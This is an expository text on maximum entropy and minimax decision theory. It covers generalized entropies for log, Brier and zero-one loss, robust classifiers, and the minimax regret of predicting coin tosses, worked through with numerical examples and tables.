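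Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that these beliefs make learning from experience impossible. If the possibilities are sequences of a hundred throws, all equally probable, then after ninety-nine sixes every result of the last throw is still equally probable, and the chance of another six is 1/6. Similarly, for Jaynes's die, maximizing the entropy of a long run of throws, each with a mean of 4.5, makes the throws independent, so the forecast for a 4 stays at 0.165 even after hundreds of throws without one. Myrvold concludes that anyone who wants learning to be possible has grounds to reject cognitive conservatism.

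The argument is also in tension with evidentialism, the view that only evidence should determine what a person believes. A mean of 4.5 fits a die that shows only 4s and 5s just as well as it fits p*. The forecaster prefers p* because the other forecast could lead to a huge loss, and the size of a possible loss is not evidence about the die. An evidentialist can still take the argument as practical advice on what to announce or how to bet, which seems to be the safer way to read it.

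### An observed average is not a known mean

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the expected value, but in Jaynes's original problem, 4.5 was the average of a large number of past throws. Maximum entropy needs a constraint on the allowed distributions, and the usual rule supplies one by setting the expected value equal to the observed average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

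The rule gives absurd results when there are few throws. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, worked through fifteen problems in which the forecaster knows only the number of throws and their average. If a single throw shows a 6, the average is 6, and the only distribution with that mean puts all its probability on 6. A forecast meant to be cautious would then incur an infinite loss if the next throw showed a 5. If the single throw shows a 5, the maximum entropy distribution with a mean of 5 gives a 6 a probability of 0.48 and a 5 only 0.25, so the forecaster considers the face that came up about half as likely as one that did not. Porta Mana finds the forecasts for a new throw still too extreme after twelve throws, but reasonable after very many.

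The defenders of maximum entropy mostly accept this point. Caticha writes that "sample averages are experimental data" and that expected values are not, and considers it a misuse of the method to substitute one for the other unless the sample is very large. Caticha adds that someone who has the full record knows more than a single average. Suppose the throws averaged 4.5 because only 4s and 5s came up. The average of their squares is then 20.5. If the forecaster imposes this as a second constraint, the only possible distribution gives 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, whereas the forecast for a 4 is 0.165 if the forecaster constrains only the average throw.

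Letting Γ reflect how uncertain the mean is partly fixes this problem within the game. The standard deviation of a die with a mean of 4.5 is at most 2.29, so the average of 20 throws has a standard error of at most 0.51. A margin of two standard errors on either side runs from about 3.5 to 5.5. Γ now includes the uniform distribution, which is the cautious forecast because it has the highest entropy. After 2,000 throws, the margin shrinks to between 4.4 and 4.6. The worst case is the lower end, so the cautious forecast is the maximum entropy distribution with a mean of 4.4, which gives a 6 a probability of about 0.33 instead of 0.35. This is far more sensible than certainty after one throw, although the width of the margin is another choice that the theory does not determine.

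The repair matters because the guarantee fails if the true mean μ lies outside Γ. The expected loss of p* is 3.283 − 0.371μ. For a fair die this is 1.985, worse than the uniform forecast's 1.792, and the uniform forecast does better whenever μ is below about 4.02.

A Bayesian can avoid the maximum entropy rule by starting from a prior over possible dice and conditioning on the observed average. Porta Mana finds one prior, based on the number of ways in which a set of frequencies can arise, that reproduces the maximum entropy forecast exactly when the number of throws is very large. A more standard Dirichlet prior that moderately favours fair dice gives a different forecast in the same limit, with a probability of about 0.39 for a 6 when the average is 4.5. So knowing only the average, even over a very long run of throws, does not single out Shannon entropy.

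### The division of outcomes and the base measure

So far the outcomes have been the six faces. Suppose instead that a number is one plus the count of heads in five coin tosses, and that its mean is again 4.5. If the forecaster treats the 32 possible toss sequences as the outcomes, maximum entropy makes the tosses independent, each with a 0.7 chance of heads. The probability of a 6 is then 0.7⁵, or 0.168, less than half its probability for the die. The most probable number is now 5, with probability 0.360.

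The two forecasts differ because 1 and 6 can each arise in only one way, while 3 and 4 can each arise in ten. The forecaster could also get the second forecast by giving the six numbers starting weights of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 and staying as close to them as the mean allows. Such weights are called a base measure, and ordinary maximum entropy for the die uses equal ones. Caticha makes the base measure explicit and treats it as a prior that new information should change as little as possible. This is reasonable when the forecaster knows about the coins. Someone who knows only that a number between 1 and 6 has a mean of 4.5 still has to choose the weights, because neither the mean nor the worst-case argument determines them.

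For continuous quantities, choosing a reference distribution is unavoidable. Any code would need infinitely many digits to transmit an exact length, so the expected number of digits is infinite for every forecast. Topsøe therefore measures how many digits a code saves relative to a reference code, which corresponds to a reference distribution. With no other information, the cautious forecast is the reference distribution itself. For a cube with sides of unknown length up to 2 cm, a uniform reference for the side gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is below 1 cm, while a uniform reference for the volume gives 1/8.

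In *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through*, Grünwald (2013) uses the game to answer part of this objection. Different descriptions of a problem can correspond to different games, each with its own best worst-case strategy, so different answers need not conflict. Grünwald applies this to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on the method used to draw it.

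Suppose the forecaster still knows that the mean of Jaynes's die is 4.5, but has to forecast only whether the next throw will be a 6. A die with that mean can show a 6 anywhere from 0% to 70% of the time. Entropy for a yes-or-no question is highest at 1/2, so the cautious forecast gives a 6 a probability of 1/2 and has a log loss of 0.693 whether or not a 6 comes up. If the forecaster instead used the probability of 0.347 from the earlier game, the worst-case expected loss would be 0.868.

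Grünwald's reply works well if the forecaster is submitting answers to two separate tasks, each with its own score, but not if the forecaster wants to know how likely a 6 is. The event and the evidence are the same in both tasks, so the forecaster cannot believe both probabilities.

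## How the cautious belief changes with the loss function

The cautious probability of a 6 rose from 0.347 to 0.5 when the question changed to just whether a 6 would come up. The cautious forecast can also change when the outcomes and evidence stay the same and only the penalty for errors differs. Grünwald and Dawid proved a general theorem that covers such cases. It combines two known ideas, the game-theoretic interpretation of maximum entropy and the idea that every decision problem has its own entropy. They regard this combination as their main contribution.

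### An entropy for every loss

Under log loss, the Shannon entropy of a distribution P is the smallest expected loss for a forecaster who knows P. The same definition works for any loss:

H(P) = min over a of L(P, a).

This is the generalized entropy of P. It measures how badly someone who knows P, and acts on it as well as possible, can still expect to do. (The amount by which another act's expected loss exceeds H(P) is that act's regret.)

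| Loss | Bayes act under P | Generalized entropy | Value for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | State P | Shannon entropy | 0.693 |
| Brier score | State P | 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities | 0.5 |
| Zero-one loss | Guess the most probable outcome | 1 minus the largest probability | 0.5 |
| Squared error, for a number | State the mean | Variance | 0.25, with tails as 0 and heads as 1 |

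Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The Brier score for a probability forecast compares each stated probability with 1 if that outcome happened and with 0 if it did not, then adds up the squared differences. A forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it stays dry. The Brier score is at most 2, for a forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome, whereas log loss can be infinite.

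All these entropies are concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies. As one distribution gradually changes into the other, each action's expected loss follows a straight line. The entropy at each point is the height of the lowest line, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave. For a yes-or-no question in which "yes" has probability p, the Brier entropy is 2p(1 − p), a smooth arch. The zero-one entropy is the smaller of p and 1 − p, a tent shape with a corner at 1/2.

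### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose the game has a saddle point, made up of nature's distribution P* and the decision maker's act a*, which may be randomized. By the argument given for the umbrella game, a* is then both a Bayes act against P* and a robust Bayes act. Grünwald and Dawid also prove that P* has the highest generalized entropy H in the allowed set Γ. Let L(P, a) be the expected loss of act a under P. For any P in Γ, H(P) is at most L(P, a*), because a* is one of the available acts. L(P, a*) is at most L(P*, a*), because nature cannot gain by moving from P* to P. L(P*, a*) equals H(P*), because a* is a Bayes act against P*. Hence H(P) ≤ H(P*).

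The theorem simplifies the search for a robust Bayes act. A direct search requires finding the worst distribution for every act and then comparing the acts. With the theorem, the decision maker can maximize H over Γ once and then look only among the Bayes acts against P*.

All of this presupposes a saddle point. One exists under the conditions given for the umbrella game: finitely many outcomes and actions, bounded losses, and a closed and convex Γ. The number of actions can also be infinite if the set of achievable losses is closed. (List the loss that an act would bring under each outcome. If a sequence of such lists approaches a limit, some act must achieve the limit.)

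Log loss is unbounded, and some problems have infinitely many outcomes, so Grünwald and Dawid also prove versions that rely on continuity. Roughly, if a sequence of allowed distributions converges, its limit must have a Bayes act that does no worse than the Bayes acts along the sequence eventually do. Another version instead requires the entropy to be smooth around P*.

When the evidence is a known mean, there is often a shortcut to finding a saddle point. If an act's loss is a straight-line function of the quantity whose mean is known, its expected loss depends only on that mean, so the act is an equalizer. If the act is also a Bayes act against some allowed distribution, the act and that distribution form a saddle point. The log-loss forecast for the die is an example.

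### Three outcomes with a known mean

Grünwald and Dawid work through an example in which a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1 and has a known mean. The quantity could be the result of a football team's next match, with −1 for a defeat, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. If the mean is 0.3, the probability of a win is 0.3 higher than the probability of a defeat. Nature can then choose only the probability of a draw, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

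| Loss | Nature's probabilities for −1, 0 and 1 | Robust Bayes act | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183, 0.333, 0.483 | State the same probabilities | 0.622 |
| Log loss | 0.195, 0.310, 0.495 | State the same probabilities | 1.030 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.133, 0.433, 0.433 | Guess 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 | 0.567 |

The shortcut gives all three rows. Under log loss, the loss follows a straight line when each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before, here about 1.59. Under the Brier score, it follows a straight line when the probabilities rise by equal amounts, here 0.15.

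Under zero-one loss, nature chooses the distribution that makes the most probable result as improbable as possible. The known mean rules out three equal probabilities, so nature makes a draw and a win equally likely. A decision maker who always guessed a win would be wrong 70% of the time if draws had probability 0.7 and wins 0.3. Guessing a draw one time in three lowers the worst case to 56.7%. The chance of error then falls linearly, from 1 after a defeat to 2/3 after a draw and 1/3 after a win, so the expected loss depends only on the mean and is 2/3 − 0.3/3 under every allowed distribution.

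Using the wrong one of the first two rows makes little difference. A forecaster who faces the Brier score but states the log-loss forecast has a worst-case expected score of 0.648 instead of 0.622. One who faces log loss but states the Brier forecast has a worst case of 1.066 instead of 1.030. Stating nature's distribution under zero-one loss is a poorer choice, with a worst-case log loss of 1.249. If the mean is 0, nature chooses equal probabilities under all three losses.

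The cautious forecasts under the Brier score and log loss differ more when the mean is 0.75. Probabilities that rose in equal steps from defeat to draw to win would give a defeat −0.042, which is impossible, so the cautious Brier forecast is instead 0 for a defeat, 0.25 for a draw and 0.75 for a win. Under log loss, the cautious forecast is about 0.038 for a defeat, 0.174 for a draw and 0.788 for a win.

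Under Brier loss, the cautious forecast gives a defeat zero probability, even though the evidence allows up to 0.125. To raise the probability of a defeat by t without changing the mean, nature must also raise the probability of a win by t and lower that of a draw by 2t. A win was already the most likely result, so this makes the result easier to predict. The forecast's expected loss is 0.375 − 0.5t, so nature does best to leave t at zero. The forecaster would still incur a loss of 1.625 after a defeat, but defeats cannot be common enough for nature to benefit. Under log loss, the same forecast would incur an infinite loss after a defeat, so the forecaster has to give a defeat some probability.

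### Whether it is a belief

A person's evidence about the match does not depend on how someone will score the forecast, so if the cautious probabilities change with the scoring, it is natural to doubt that they are beliefs.

Squared error gives the clearest case for this doubt. Suppose the decision maker has to predict the result as a number, again with a mean of 0.3. The best prediction is 0.3 whichever allowed distribution is true. The generalized entropy is the variance, which nature maximizes by giving a defeat probability 0.35, a win 0.65 and a draw zero. It would be absurd to believe that the team never draws, since the evidence allows draws to have a probability of 0.7. Predicting 0.3 is still sensible, because it doesn't commit the decision maker to that belief.

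On this view, the decision maker's belief is the allowed set Γ, which stays the same whatever the loss. The loss affects only which action the decision maker chooses. The drawback is that many questions no longer have a single answer. For example, the decision maker believes only that the probability of a draw lies between 0 and 0.7.

Someone who wants a single answer can reply that the evidence supports the whole set, so picking one member is already a decision, and every decision needs some standard of error. A construction in Grünwald and Dawid supports this reply. In it, a person states a distribution Q, takes a Bayes act against Q, and incurs the resulting loss. Someone who knows the true distribution cannot do better than to state it, so almost any decision problem is also a forecasting problem. If a belief is whatever probabilities a person is prepared to act on, the cautious forecast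 counts as a belief, at least for the problem at hand.

A defender of this second view can keep the belief the same whatever the stakes by using one measure of accuracy for all purposes, as Landes and Williamson do with log loss. But the Brier score is also a respectable measure of accuracy, and at a mean of 0.75 the cautious belief under log loss gives a defeat some probability, while under the Brier score it gives a defeat none. Keeping the belief stable therefore depends on a good argument for choosing one measure over the other.

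Treating tasks separately also causes a problem. Suppose the forecaster with a mean of 0.3 submits one forecast under log loss and another under the Brier score, and cares about the sum of the two losses. Nature must choose one distribution for both tasks, so by the theorem it maximizes the sum of the two entropies. This gives a draw a probability of 0.319, which the forecaster should state in both forecasts. Treated separately, the tasks gave 0.310 and 0.333. The joint treatment removes this inconsistency, but each new task can now change the answer to the old ones, even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about football. It would be strange for an opinion to change in this way, though acceptable for a plan of action. The first view therefore seems safer, because it treats Γ as the belief and nature's distribution as a step in working out what to do.

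### Where maximizing entropy is not enough

The theorem guarantees that a* is a Bayes act against P*, but other Bayes acts against P* need not be robust, as in the umbrella decision.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question with no evidence and zero-one loss. Entropy is highest when both answers have probability 1/2. Every way of guessing is then a Bayes act, since each is right half the time. But a person who always guesses "yes" will always be wrong if the answer is "no". Only a fair coin toss guarantees an expected loss of 1/2. Grünwald and Dawid call finding the maximum entropy distribution "of no help whatsoever" for this problem.

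Under zero-one loss, a guess that is optimal for the maximum entropy distribution may not be safe, because the entropy curve has a corner at its maximum. Each way of guessing has an expected loss that is a straight line in p. Many of these lines touch the corner without crossing below the curve, but only the level one never rises above the corner's height. The Brier entropy curve is smooth at its maximum, so only one line touches it there without crossing below it, and that line is level. A forecaster who states the maximum entropy distribution under the Brier score is therefore safe.

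With a mean of 0.3, maximizing the zero-one entropy helps a little more. It rules out guessing a defeat but doesn't determine how to divide the guesses between a draw and a win. The straight-line condition determines that division. If the mean is 0, even this condition leaves a choice, because any act that guesses a draw with probability 1/3 is robust. One such act guesses a win the rest of the time and never a defeat, although nothing in the evidence favours wins over defeats.

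A worse failure is possible when the set of allowed distributions is not convex, because the maximum entropy distribution may then have no robust Bayes act. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.8, and the loss is the Brier score. The entropies are 0.18 and 0.32, so maximizing entropy picks 0.8. If the true probability is 0.1, the expected score of that forecast is 1.16. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.5 in both cases, and every other forecast has a higher expected score in at least one of them. Grünwald and Dawid give a geometric example of the same failure, where the allowed distributions form the surface of a sphere around the uniform distribution.

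The remedy here is to add all mixtures to Γ before maximizing the entropy. The allowed probabilities of heads then run from 0.1 to 0.8, and the Brier entropy is highest at 0.5. As in the umbrella game, adding mixtures does not make the forecaster's problem harder.

### Predicting one thing from another

Most practical forecasts use information about the case at hand, as when a doctor predicts a disease from symptoms. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) extended the theorem to such problems. The decision maker sees X, wants to predict Y, and chooses a rule that assigns an act to each value of X. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the smallest expected loss any such rule can achieve. Nature's best choice is the allowed distribution with the highest conditional entropy.

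For example, suppose that half of all emails contain the word "prize" and 80% of those are spam, but the designer of a spam filter knows nothing about the rest. Nature makes the other emails as hard to classify as possible, so half of them are spam. Under log loss, the cautious forecasts of spam are 0.8 for emails with the word and 0.5 for the others. Under zero-one loss, the filter should mark every email containing "prize" as spam and toss a coin for the others. This guarantees an expected error rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 35%. A filter that let all the other emails through could be wrong up to 60% of the time. Few people would want a coin toss to decide whether they receive half of their emails, but under zero-one loss, blocking a legitimate email is no worse than letting spam through.

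Letting the other emails through is also a Bayes rule against nature's distribution, so ties are again a problem. Farnia and Tse therefore prove two versions of their theorem. If the Bayes rules change continuously with the distribution, every Bayes rule against the maximum entropy distribution is robust. Zero-one loss doesn't meet this condition, because a small change in the probabilities can switch the best guess. For zero-one loss, they prove only that at least one of the Bayes rules is robust.

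A genetic study might record three million positions in the genome, each with three possible values, and no sample is large enough to estimate a distribution over all the combinations. Farnia and Tse therefore define Γ by fixing the distribution of X to the one in the data and requiring only that certain averages linking X with Y be close to their observed values. With squared error, the robust rule is then least-squares linear regression. With log loss, it is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. These are two of the most widely used methods in statistics. With zero-one loss, the robust rule is a new classifier that randomizes. Finding the fixed linear rule with the fewest errors on the training data is computationally intractable in general, but when the decision maker can randomize, the worst-case problem is convex and a computer can solve it efficiently.

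### Recent minimax classifiers

A minimax risk classifier is a rule with the smallest worst-case probability of error over an allowed set of this kind. If the true distribution is in the set, the rule's true probability of error is no higher than the worst case. Computing the rule exactly can be slow because the standard formulation has a separate constraint for every training example and every non-empty group of classes, or 1,023 per example with ten classes. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, add constraints only as they are needed. This made learning up to 10 times faster in general and around 100 times faster with many classes.

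The optimal rule usually randomizes, which users may not want. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, study rules that combine many simple classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions. They point out that always choosing the answer to which the randomized rule gives the higher probability at most doubles the error rate, because whenever this fixed choice is wrong, the randomized rule would have been wrong with probability at least 1/2. In practice the fixed choice often makes fewer errors than the randomized rule.

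Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, connect zero-one loss and log loss by a continuous range of losses. If a classifier gives probability h to the correct class, its loss is

β(1 − h^(1/β)).

When β = 1, the loss is 1 − h, the chance that a randomized guess is wrong. As β grows, it approaches −ln h, which is log loss. Under log loss, nature's probabilities are the same as the classifier's. For values of β in between, nature's probabilities are proportional to h^((β−1)/β), so they are closer to equal than the classifier's. Under zero-one loss (β = 1), nature gives equal probability to all the classes that the classifier sometimes guesses, as it did with a draw and a win.

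For the football match, with a mean of 0.3 and β = 2, nature's probabilities are 0.183, 0.333 and 0.483, the same as under the Brier score, but the decision maker's best reply is now to state 0.089, 0.294 and 0.617. Two losses can therefore share a least favourable distribution but have different optimal forecasts.

Bondugula and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize images and randomly corrupted some of the training labels. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the gap between the probabilities that a classifier states and how often the classes actually occur. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard image collections with 10 and 100 classes. The figures are averages over five runs, in percent:

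| Method | CIFAR-10, clean labels: accuracy | Calibration error | CIFAR-100, 40% corrupted labels: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, zero-one loss | 89.31 | 73.00 | 41.99 | 60.46 |
| Minimax, intermediate loss | 91.01 | 5.53 | 52.65 | 23.54 |
| Ordinary training, intermediate loss | 90.55 | 6.14 | 51.37 | 37.16 |
| Log loss | 90.80 | 5.71 | 42.32 | 6.06 |

With clean labels, the zero-one classifier was nearly as accurate as the others, but its probabilities were useless as forecasts. This fits the football example, where 1/3 and 2/3 were the rates at which to guess each result, not forecasts of how often it would happen.

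On CIFAR-100 with corrupted labels, the minimax classifier with an intermediate loss was about ten percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained with log loss. Most of that gain seems to come from the loss rather than the minimax game, since ordinary training with an intermediate loss was only 1.3 points behind. On a simpler set of clothing images with 40% of labels corrupted, ordinary training was about one point ahead. The minimax classifier had a clearer advantage over ordinary training in calibration, though log loss had by far the lowest calibration error on the corrupted CIFAR-100 data.

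The worst-case guarantee probably played little part in these results. Bondugula and colleagues chose the width of the allowed set by trial and error, and settled on one far smaller than the width at which the set is guaranteed to contain the true distribution. Corrupted labels also shift the observed averages away from the true ones. Mazuelas and Álvarez do have a bound that covers wrong labels of any kind, including deliberate tampering. It limits how much the error can exceed that of learning from unlimited correct data, and the limit grows with the share of wrong labels and with how far they pull the learned weights from their ideal values.

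## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret in predicting coin tosses

Myrvold objected that cautious beliefs can make learning from experience impossible. This happens to a forecaster who predicts 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias and minimizes the worst-case loss. Before each toss, the forecaster sees the earlier results and states a probability of heads. The loss is the total log loss in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual results. That product is the probability of the whole sequence under the forecaster's rule, so choosing a rule means choosing a distribution Q over all sequences of 1,000 tosses.

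Nature chooses θ, the probability of heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows θ has an expected loss of 1,000 × h(θ) bits, where h(θ) is the Shannon entropy of one toss. This entropy is highest for a fair coin, at one bit, so nature chooses a fair coin and the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 before every toss. Like the uniform forecast for an unknown die, this forecast loses the same amount whatever happens. The loss here is 1,000 bits, and every other rule has a higher worst-case loss.

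Now suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Even after 90 heads in the first 100 tosses, the forecaster keeps predicting heads with probability 1/2 until the end. The total loss is 1,000 bits, while someone who knew the bias would expect to lose 469. The forecaster cannot use the evidence because any rule that responds to a run of heads does slightly worse on a fair coin than always predicting 1/2, and a fair coin is the worst case.

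### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

The remedy is to measure the forecaster's regret against someone who knows θ. If P is the distribution of the sequence for a coin with bias θ, the expected regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the die problem, now summed over whole sequences x:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is asymmetric. Assigning probability 1/2 to heads when the coin is two-headed gives a loss of one bit per toss, but being certain of heads when the coin is fair gives an infinite expected loss.

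The forecaster who always says 1/2 has a regret of 1,000 × (1 − h(θ)) bits. This regret is zero for a fair coin, 531 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 1,000 bits for a two-headed coin.

Under worst-case regret, nature no longer has a reason to always choose a fair coin. A fair coin causes a large loss even for someone who knows it is fair, but regret excludes that loss. As in Wald's estimation problem, a coin that was always fair would cause no regret. To cause regret, nature has to choose coins whose bias is hard to identify in advance but whose tosses are easy to predict for someone who knows the bias.

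With a single toss, nature's best choice is an equal chance of a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. The forecaster's best prediction is then 1/2, which loses one bit, while someone who knew the coin would lose nothing. With two tosses, the first result would distinguish these two coins, so nature does better by sometimes choosing a fair coin. The least favourable prior gives probability 15/34 to each of the first two coins and 2/17 to a fair coin, for a regret of 1.09 bits. After one head, the forecaster's probability of another is 16/17, so the forecaster does learn from the first toss, though rather hastily.

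The benchmark for regret has to be someone who knows the coin's bias but not the results of the tosses. Someone who knew every result in advance would lose nothing, so regret against that person would equal the loss itself, and nature would again choose the fair coin.

### The redundancy-capacity theorem

Suppose nature draws θ from a prior w. Let M be the resulting distribution of the sequence, which is the average of the distributions P weighted by w. Since log(P/Q) = log(P/M) + log(M/Q), the forecaster's average regret splits into two parts:

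average of D(P‖Q) = average of D(P‖M) + D(M‖Q).

The last term is never negative and is zero only if Q = M, so the best reply to the prior is to forecast with M, as a Bayesian with prior w would. The remaining regret, the average of D(P‖M), is the mutual information between the bias and the tosses. It is the number of bits the tosses are expected to reveal about the bias, and also the number a forecaster would save on average by learning the bias beforehand.

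Nature wants the prior that makes this quantity largest. According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, the result equals the smallest regret that the forecaster can guarantee:

min over Q of max over θ of D(P‖Q) = max over w of the mutual information.

Coding theorists call regret "redundancy", meaning the extra digits a code uses because its designer did not know the source. The capacity of a noisy channel is the largest mutual information between its input and output. Here the input is the coin's bias and the output is the sequence of tosses. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) traces the framework to Davisson, who introduced minimax redundancy in 1973, and credits Haussler (1997) with a general minimax theorem for relative entropy.

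The theorem also suggests why the regret should be small. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within an error of roughly 1/√1,000, so they can distinguish only a few dozen coins with different biases. Identifying one coin out of 32 takes five bits. Nature cannot cause much more regret than that, because the tosses cannot reveal much more about the coin.

### Jeffreys's prior and the cost of learning

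For a smooth prior with density w and a large number of tosses n, the regret at bias θ is approximately

½ log₂(n/2πe) + log₂[√J(θ)/w(θ)].

J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how well one toss distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a coin it is 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. Nature would choose a θ to which the prior gives too little density compared with √J(θ). The forecaster can remove every such weak spot by making w proportional to √J(θ), which is Jeffreys's prior. Here it is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, and the forecast before each toss is

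(heads so far + 1/2) / (tosses so far + 1).

Under Jeffreys' prior, the predicted probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 0.75 after one head, and is 0.896 after 90 heads in 100 tosses. Clarke and Barron (1994) showed in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk* that nature's best prior approaches Jeffreys' prior as the number of tosses grows.

*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) gives Clarke and Barron's general formula for the minimax expected regret with d unknown parameters. It is (d/2) log(n/(2πe)) + log C, where C is the integral of the square root of the Fisher information (of its determinant, if d is more than 1). A coin has d = 1 and C = π. For n = 1,000 tosses, the formula gives 2.94 + 1.65, or about 4.6 bits. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the forecaster who minimizes worst-case regret therefore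 has an expected total loss of 469.0 + 4.6, or about 474 bits, compared with 1,000 for the forecaster who minimizes worst-case loss.

The table compares three rules over 1,000 tosses, with all figures in bits. The uniform prior gives the forecast (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

| Probability of heads | Expected loss if the bias is known | Regret of always saying 1/2 | Regret with a uniform prior | Regret with Jeffreys's prior |
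|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 881 | 119 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 531 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

If the coin is fair, the forecaster who uses Jeffreys's prior has a regret of 4.6 bits from learning the coin's bias instead of assuming it is fair. This is a small loss in exchange for protection against a biased coin. Doubling the number of tosses adds only half a bit to the regret, so the regret for a million tosses is about 9.6 bits.

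The last row shows that Jeffreys's prior is not exactly minimax. For a coin that always lands the same way, *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) gives its excess over the minimax value as ½ log₂(2e), or 1.2 bits, which does not disappear with more tosses. A prior with slightly more weight near 0 and 1 removes the excess. In practice, people often accept it for the sake of a simple rule. *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020), for example, builds a compression method on the add-one-half rule because the optimal worst-case code is hard to implement.

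The exact least favourable prior still depends on the planned number of tosses, as it did in Wald's estimation problem. Grünwald and Dawid note that it typically puts all its weight on separate values of θ, as it does for one and two tosses. But the dependence weakens as the planned number grows, because the priors approach Jeffreys's prior, whereas under squared error they kept narrowing around 1/2. Two people planning 10,000 and 20,000 tosses would make almost the same forecasts from the same data. This makes Jeffreys's prior much easier to accept as an opinion about a coin, although someone with an ordinary coin has good reason to put more weight near 1/2.

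The add-one-half rule also has a guarantee that does not assume the results come from a coin. The benchmark is a forecaster who sees all 1,000 results in advance but must state the same probability before every toss. Takeuchi and Barron give the minimax regret against this benchmark as ½ log₂(n/2π) + log₂ π, which is 5.3 bits for n = 1,000. The add-one-half rule has a regret of at most 5.8 bits on any sequence.

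Low regret guarantees a low loss only if the benchmark's loss is also low. If the results strictly alternate between heads and tails, the best constant forecast is 1/2, and the add-one-half rule loses about 1,005 bits even though the pattern is obvious. Applying the rule separately to odd and even tosses would reduce the loss to 10.6 bits, but having two unknown biases instead of one raises the minimax expected regret from 4.6 bits to 8.2. A forecaster still has to decide which patterns are worth allowing for, because minimizing regret does not settle that.

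### The derived game

Replacing loss by regret does not require a new minimax theory. Starting from any game with loss L and generalized entropy H, Grünwald and Dawid construct a derived game in which nature chooses θ and the decision maker's loss for an action a is

L(P, a) − H(P),

where P is again the distribution that θ determines. This is the regret of a. The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so the best reply to a given prior is the same in both games. It does depend on θ, so the two games can have different least favourable priors.

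The generalized entropy of the derived game is H(M) minus the average of H(P). This difference is the expected value of learning θ, and under log loss it equals the mutual information. The redundancy-capacity theorem is therefore the maximum entropy theorem from the previous section, applied to the derived game.

Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under mild technical conditions, the assumptions behind one of their main minimax theorems carry over from the original game to the derived one. The main extra requirement is that H(P) is bounded below as θ varies, which holds for the coin because entropy is never negative. Wald's estimation problem already had the form of a derived game. If the decision maker forecasts the next toss under the Brier score, the regret of stating q is 2(q − θ)², twice the squared error.

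### Savage's case for regret

Savage argued for minimizing worst-case regret with a story about a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder means a loss of 1 either way. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it is defective. Someone who minimizes worst-case loss buys a new ladder, which may be reasonable here.

Suppose a free test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the ladder is sound or defective. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The loss from buying a new one is never more than 1, so the owner throws the old ladder away even when it passes. The same happens with any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder, however rarely. Savage found this "absurd on the face of it".

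Buying a new ladder unnecessarily has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Without the test, the owner can limit the worst-case expected regret to 1.64 by randomizing between keeping and replacing the ladder. Following the test reduces it to 0.9, and also replacing about a quarter of the ladders that pass reduces it to 0.67. Under the regret criterion, the owner has a reason to look at the evidence, as the forecaster did once the coin's entropy no longer counted.

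Savage at first thought that minimizing worst-case regret was Wald's idea. Wald treated problems in which the right action has no loss as typical, and in those problems minimizing worst-case regret is the same as minimizing worst-case loss. But Wald told Savage that the regret version was Savage's invention, and was "tentatively sympathetic" to it, though he never discussed it in print. Savage disliked the word "regret" because it seemed too emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out how much they have lost.

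Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, considers a medical counterpart of the ladder problem, choosing between treatments after a randomized trial. A planner who maximizes the worst-case outcome ignores the trial data. In common trials with balanced designs, minimizing the largest regret approximately amounts to choosing the treatment that did better in the trial, as most people would.

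Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that someone minimizing worst-case regret would never pay for certain relevant experiments. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that one can always devise some experiment this person would pay for, whereas in some problems a person minimizing worst-case loss would pay for none. Sadler adds that a Bayesian would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. This seems a sufficient answer, since a relevant experiment may be unlikely to change the decision.

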